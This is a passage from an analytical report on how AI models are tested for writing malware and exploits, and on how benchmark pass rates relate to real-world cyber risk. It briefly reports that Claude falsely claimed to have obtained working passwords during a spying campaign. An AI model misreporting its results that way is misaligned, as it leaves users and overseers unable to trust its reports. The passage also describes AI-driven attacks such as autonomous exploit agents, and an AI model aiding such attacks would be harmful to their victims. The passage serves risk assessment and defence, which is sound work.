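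A further experiment restricted the models to code that fitted a formal grammar, and scores fell. Hortea and colleagues suggest that strict rules prevent a model from producing some working programs. The particular grammar may have caused the drop, because the simplified Python version in the appendix leaves out common constructions, such as picking an item from a list by its position, and the models had to work without them.

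### A size threshold that rests on one model

Hortea and colleagues conclude that there is a threshold of ability, and they describe a sharp improvement between one and two billion parameters. Models under 300 million parameters never succeeded with the plain description, those with 360 and 500 million sometimes did, and only the 1.5-billion-parameter model became reliable on both tasks.

Only one of the seven models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, is in that range, so a sharp improvement there could equally be a peculiarity of that model. The improvement also appears only with certain descriptions. In the Python baseline, the Qwen model with a third as many parameters did at least as well on both tasks.

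At the lower end of the threshold, the effects of size and training are hard to separate. Of the four smallest models, two had no training in following instructions, one had learned only Lua, and none was a general code model. Their failure is unsurprising and doesn't show what a well-trained code model with 200 million parameters could do. Zero passes in 100 is also consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

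Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that training can matter as much as size. In Zi and colleagues' tests, a general Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 65.9%. Scores within the Qwen family rose fairly gradually from there to 86.6% at 14 billion parameters. To find a threshold, researchers would need to test models of several sizes from one family, trained in the same way, including some between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

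### What the significance tests can decide

The paper reports no significant difference between the three models that passed file listing in Python (all p-values were above 0.84) and calls them statistically indistinguishable. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good, so values this high look like strong reassurance that they are.

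The test is a poor basis for that conclusion. It ranks the results of all the models together and compares their average ranks, so the result for any two models depends on which others are included. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that a closely related test can miss real differences for this reason. In one simulation, a direct comparison detected a real difference between two methods 94% of the time. The rank test, with three much better methods also in the pool, detected it less than 5% of the time. They recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared.

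The recovered counts show the same effect here. With all seven models in the pool, including four that scored only zeros, the gap between the smaller Qwen model (25 passes) and SmolLM2 360M (14 passes) has a p-value of 0.844, which agrees with the paper. A direct rank comparison of the two models' ten runs gives a p-value of about 0.04, which rises to about 0.11 after a standard correction for making three comparisons (all calculated). These results suggest a real difference but don't prove one, and they don't show that the models are equal.

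The pool can also make weak evidence look strong. In Lua, the larger Qwen model had six passes and every other model had none. The paper reports this as significant at p < 0.001, and the recovered counts give p = 0.0009. But comparing the larger Qwen model directly with any one other model, by the number of runs with a pass, gives p = 0.011, or about 0.065 after a correction for six comparisons (calculated). The larger Qwen model is probably better at Lua, and its later results support that, but the six passes alone are modest evidence.

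### A process with a time limit

Hortea and colleagues write that they ran the generated code in an isolated sandbox, but the main text describes only a child process with a time limit of about 15 seconds. Code run this way can normally use the tester's files and network.

The appendices add some detail about the tests but little about isolation. The file-listing test uses a temporary folder that the harness deletes afterwards. The remote-access test uses a simulated or threaded network, and its client connects from the same machine. Neither the main text nor the appendices describe a container, a virtual machine, a restricted user account or a block on outside traffic. The experiments ran on a bare-metal server, meaning the operating system ran directly on the hardware.

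The laboratory may have had protections that the paper doesn't mention, as was probably true of some of the malware papers that Rossow and colleagues surveyed. But a remote-access program that passes the test obeys whoever connects to it, so unless a firewall is in the way, someone other than the tester could control it until the harness stops it. Since the test's own client ran on the same machine, blocking all outside connections would have removed this danger without changing the results. In 2021, Chen and colleagues had used stronger isolation than a child process for ordinary programming exercises.

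Stopping a process also doesn't always stop the programs it started. Restoring a clean machine between runs would have removed anything left over from the previous run and helped explain the run in which every program failed.

### Why the models are not yet a replacement

Hortea and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Its two tasks cover only a small part of what malware does, and its two languages leave out several that attackers use. At a temperature of 0.2, the smaller models may have missed working programs that more varied sampling would have produced. The study used the models in their original form, but an attacker would probably compress one to save space, which could make it worse at writing code. Further training on the tasks could make it better. The tests check whether a program works, but not how robust it is or whether security software would detect it. The researchers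 also note that stricter tests could change the scores.

The researchers conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough to replace handwritten malware logic and still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware. They expect the model size needed for reliable results to fall as small models improve.

The best scores are compatible with the first part of that conclusion because small changes to the request could sharply lower them. With the stepwise description and examples, the larger Qwen model's pass@5 was at least 99.2% on both tasks in both languages. But when the request for a remote-access program in Lua also asked the model to reason first, pass@5 fell from 99.2% to zero. An attacker could try many requests in advance and keep the best one, so this fragility is less of an obstacle for a fixed task than for one that first arises on a victim's machine. The study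 didn't test the second kind of task, for which a built-in model would be most useful.

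## What a pass rate says about real-world risk

In the small-model study, a remote-access program passed if it answered one connection from the same machine. To be useful to an intruder, it would also have to work on an unfamiliar computer, go undetected and fit in with the rest of an attack. It adds to real-world risk only if someone chooses to use it and it lets them do more than they already could. A pass rate doesn't measure any of these things, so estimating harm requires other evidence.

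### From a passing program to harm

A program that works in the laboratory may fail elsewhere because the target runs a different software version or has a defence that the test left out. Claude Mythos Preview lost most of its ExploitGym successes when researchers switched on standard defences. The model could at least write a new exploit for the defended target, which a finished program can't do.

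Most tests, like AISI's simulated company network, have no defender. On a real network, a program that works as intended can still be useless because security software removes it within minutes.

An attack usually needs several programs or steps to work together. Suppose one needs four programs, and a model has an 18% chance of writing each correctly per try. If the tries are independent, the calculated chance that all four programs work is about 1 in 1,000 with one try at each. It rises to 16% with five tries at each and a reliable way to recognise a working program.

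A working exploit may still do no harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from May, the first zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid username and password. A test of the exploit alone could have recorded a pass. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google thinks its early discovery may have stopped them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered too.

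Attackers can also get malicious code without using a model. A criminal who already has a reliable remote-access program gains little from a model that writes another one, even if the model has a high pass rate.

### The case that scores miss adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many researchers treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard, such as a model that writes exploits, but its score provides only part of the information needed to estimate frequency, and none about damage.

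The rest of the frequency estimate depends on whether attackers would want to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the technology company Cisco, list four reasons attackers might: lower costs, more targets at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of evading defences. To estimate damage, they consider how capable and ill-intentioned the likely users are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it enables.

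Phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages, is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability that did not have the expected effect. Models could write fluent phishing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If that is right, the supply of web addresses limited phishing more than the work of writing emails did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption of the models could also explain the figures. A count of reported attacks would also miss any increase in how many people each attack fooled.

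They draw a similar lesson from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a recognition system misreads them. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but they found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the mathematical form of the technique to cause harm. Criminals who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, like wearing a mask.

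For their own case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose an ordinary use of AI, in which an attacker asks a chat assistant for help with small technical tasks. They wrote 100 requests based on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. An administrator might make many of the same requests. A program marked each answer by looking for expected phrases or running the script in a container, and the researchers repeated the test five times.

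| Model | Compliance rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

Despite these figures, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. The assistants made attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn known techniques, but did not enable attacks on a much larger scale. A complete beginner could not carry out a whole attack even with an assistant's help.

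The argument that a score is not a risk estimate is convincing. The "moderate" rating is less convincing, because it rests on the researchers' judgement of each factor and the paper gives no rule for combining them. Another analyst could accept every number in the table and still choose "low" or "high". None of the 100 requests covered getting into a network or moving from one machine to another, so the results give little evidence of how much an assistant would help with a whole operation.

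The paper describes developments that would raise the rating and that researchers can watch for. One is a freely downloadable model, without safety training, that answers far more of the questions correctly. Another is an openly available tool that automates the work a ransomware gang does after it breaks into a network.

### Why testers measure a capability before anyone uses it

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the main counterargument, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. A small change in price or technology can make an impractical attack practical. On this view, broad testing gives early warning, because attackers can't adopt an ability that models don't have. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

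Early testing is useful because a benchmark can give a result before a model's release, whereas crime statistics arrive after the harm. The warning may still be short, since one freely downloadable model was less than seven months behind a comparable commercial one in AISI's tests. A developer can use those months to add safeguards to its own service, but it can't add them to copies of someone else's model that people already have.

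A low score can also reflect weak testing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that an attacker may build a better harness than the benchmark's. AISI's tests showed that a small token budget can also hide what a model can do. A pass in a sound test shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the tester may not have found the right conditions.

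### Whether the attacker can pick out the working program

Pass@k assumes that someone can find a working program among the k samples. A tester uses a test oracle to do this. An attacker can either test the programs on a private copy of the target or try them on the real target, where a failure may have consequences.

In the small-model study, the larger Qwen model passed the plainly worded file-listing task in Python on 18% of its tries. At that rate, five independent tries produce at least one working program 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.82^5 = 0.63. The study's pass@5 of 72% is higher because the passes happened to be spread very evenly across its ten runs. The 63% applies to an attacker who can fail in private without consequences.

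Now suppose that the attacker must use the real target, and that each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempt, perhaps because a defender notices and blocks the connection. A try fails without ending the attempt with probability 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. The chance of eventual success, with no limit on the number of tries, is

0.18 × (1 + 0.41 + 0.41² + …) = 0.18 / (1 − 0.41) = 0.31

This table repeats the calculation for other costs of failure.

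| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | Success within five tries | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 54% | 69% |
| 50% | 30% | 31% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

When a failure often ends the attempt, more tries hardly help, and pass@1 becomes a better guide than pass@5. Such failures matter much less for a reliable model. A model with a 90% chance of success per try, and the same 50% chance that a failure ends the attempt, eventually succeeds 95% of the time (calculated).

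There is good evidence that some attackers test in private. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which suggests that they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. It also saw a North Korean group, APT45, send a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. An attacker targeting widely used software can usually install a copy and test on that. A company's internal network, with its particular settings and defences, is harder to copy, so a program that works in private may still fail there.

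Other people skip the testing. In October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after the release of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Security researchers had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A program picked at random from that group would probably have been less likely to work than pass@k implies. The broken code still did some harm by taking up defenders' time.

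### What a working program costs and how easily defenders recognise it

When an attacker can test in private, a low pass rate mostly raises the price of a working program. If each try costs 10 cents and 18% of tries pass, a working program costs about 56 cents on average (10 ÷ 0.18). *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, May 2026) gives real prices for a larger task, writing four-part programs that steal data. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 of these programs and confirmed in a sandbox that each one worked.

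Each working program cost an average of $0.41 to $0.73 with the provider's discount for repeated text, or $0.44 to $1.16 at full price. These figures exclude the model calls used to write the tests, about three for every four calls used to write the programs (calculated). The true cost was therefore higher, but still trivial next to what a successful theft could earn, so price alone would not stop a criminal who can get access to the model.

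The same study shows why a program that works may not be useful for long. Security software often recognises malware by a signature, a fragment that appears in every known version. Although the programs differed greatly, Hortea and colleagues found a single signature that detected every complete program in a set of 100. One signature also detected every version of two of the four parts, while the other two parts needed up to three.

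This result is encouraging for defenders, but it is a best case because the researchers looked for the signature after they had all 100 versions and tested it on those same versions. A defender might start with one sample and have to guess which fragments will appear in the next. The signature must also not match ordinary software. The researchers reduced false alarms by excluding fragments made up only of standard language terms, but finding out how many remain would require testing the signature on a large collection of harmless programs.

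Besides testing whether each program works, a tester could record whether common security products detect it. Readers could then see how many working programs escape detection. That figure would go out of date quickly, because defenders add signatures as they find new malware.

### What attackers have done so far

Records of real attacks cover the steps that laboratory tests leave out. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time and had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. In the same month, Anthropic reported on an espionage group it calls GTG-1002. Hortea and colleagues describe the group's campaign as apparently the first reported large-scale spying operation in which an AI agent did most of the work, from reconnaissance to data theft, with limited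 human involvement.

Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results. They faced the same difficulty as someone picking out a working program from a model's attempts. For attackers and researchers alike, an agent's own report of success is unreliable evidence that it succeeded.

By the middle of 2026, AI was doing larger parts of some attacks. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of agents. Within six hours, the attacker had planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys from other organisations, with the agents fixing problems as they arose. But Google said in that September report that it had not yet seen fully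 autonomous attacks on real targets.

Two months later, Google had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed, according to Help Net Security. The system analyzed security fixes for popular web applications to identify the flaw each one repaired, then wrote and launched an exploit, with no person involved. The server also held data stolen from victims. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls it the first case the company has identified in which models automated everything from finding the flaw to breaking in.

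In November, the FBI also warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool for AI-driven penetration testing that attackers had used since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that openly available automation, among other developments, would considerably raise their estimate of risk. Their "moderate" rating was reasonable for the chat assistants they tested, but it should not be applied to agents in late 2026.

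John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mainly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. In an August campaign against users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, for example, attackers used models to test known flaws and list targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations. Google also found that the new AI tools leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect.

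None of these reports gives a success rate that can be compared with a benchmark. Investigators who find a server full of stolen data can't tell from it how many targets the attacker failed to enter. Google also learned of exploit_agent partly because its operator was careless, and more careful attackers may escape notice. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no record with a model provider. But investigators may also attribute too much to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that a model helped with the May zero-day, but it based this partly on the style of the code, including textbook-like comments and an invented severity score.

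Help Net Security reports 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but one month can be unusual, and defenders with AI tools may also be finding more attacks they would once have missed.

### Measuring uplift and estimating harm

Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use a model, and comparing the results. The group without the model needs its ordinary tools, including search engines and existing attack software, or the trial will exaggerate the model's benefit. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make the same point about benchmarks, which often report a model's score without showing how well an attacker could do by other means.

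Uplift trials need many participants. If 20% of people without a model finish the task and 40% of people with one do, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated). Skilled attackers are hard to recruit, so researchers often have to use students or security staff. Their results may not carry over to criminals, who have more time and different tools.

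A trial of this kind is also a poor fit for an agent that works alone, because a person using one may do no better on any single attack but be able to run 50 at once. Time and cost are then better measures of uplift than the share of tasks finished. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 analysis by METR in which AI did tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. That comparison covers only tasks that both could complete, so it leaves out the money spent on tasks the AI could not do.

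A quantitative risk model combines such estimates. In a simple version, the expected harm in a year is the number of attackers, times the attacks each one attempts, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the average loss. As an invented example, suppose that 100 attackers each attempt ten attacks a year and succeed 30% of the time, which gives 300 successful attacks. If a model raises their success rate to 33%, the total rises to 330. If it instead doubles the number of attacks they attempt and the success rate stays at 30%, the total rises to 600. A benchmark score might help an analyst estimate the change in success rate, but it would be little help in estimating the change in the number of attacks, which is closer to what Google describes.

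Errors multiply in these models. If each of the four factors could be twice or half its estimated value, the answer could be 16 times too high or too low. The factors are also not independent, because attackers and defenders react to each other. A wave of attacks on one program may lead its users to install the fix, which lowers the chance of success for later attackers. The models are more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for predicting a sum of money.

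### What goes into a "Critical" rating

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone can measure the harm a model does. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that framework defines the level by what a model can do, with no pass-rate threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

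No single test can establish a model's real-world risk. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests as rough indicators. It can then add closer investigations, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and assessments by outside organisations. An internal safety group weighs the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

In outside tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's and Irregular's simulated networks but not against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Someone has to weigh these results to judge the model's Critical rating, because neither settles it alone. The simulated networks had known solutions, which limits how far the successes support the rating, and the failures are limited evidence against it because a hardened target may have no solution that anyone could find within the test's budget.

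A developer can also act before the evidence is complete. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach the Critical level, and tightened its internal controls. That approach makes sense when a poor harness or a small token budget can cause tests to miss an ability, because waiting for proof could delay safeguards that are already needed.

A Critical rating describes what the model could do without restrictions, not the risk the released product poses. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits full access to a small group. The remaining risk depends on how well those restrictions hold and whether anyone can steal the model or build a similar one.

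### When a pass rate is too high or too low a guide

The same score can overstate the danger from one attacker and understate it from another. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* explains that highly targeted attackers hesitate to hand important steps to unpredictable agents, because a mistake that gets noticed could lose them expensive tools or access that took a long time to gain. For a spy with one chance at one ministry, the 63% from five tries with no penalty for failure is far too optimistic. Using even the 31% means assuming that the program will work on a network the spy has never seen.

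Ransomware gangs, and the brokers who sell them access to networks, care more about volume and can accept many failures because there is always another target. A program that works on only 1% of the computers it reaches still succeeds about 100 times in an attack on 10,000. Programs are also easy to copy. If a model writes one working exploit in 100 tries, its pass@1 is 1%, but the attacker can use that exploit against every organisation that has not fixed the flaw, so the low score greatly understates the danger.

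Pass rates also tend to overstate risk when the tests are weak, the laboratory has no defences, or existing tools already do the task well. Even for a difficult exploit, how much a high score matters depends on how many organisations run the affected software and how quickly they install fixes.

Pass rates tend to understate risk when the test rejects output that an attacker could still use. When a model is tested alone, code that nearly works counts as a failure. An attacker with some skill can repair that code, combine parts of several failed programs, or take over from an agent that has become stuck.

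Budgets can have a similar effect. Google said in September that the cost of advanced models and computing power was one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. But in cases that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2026, criminals broke into cloud accounts and used AI models at the owners' expense. The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases, according to Help Net Security. A benchmark that stops each attempt at a few dollars' worth of tokens may therefore underestimate how often a model would succeed for an attacker who is spending a victim's money.
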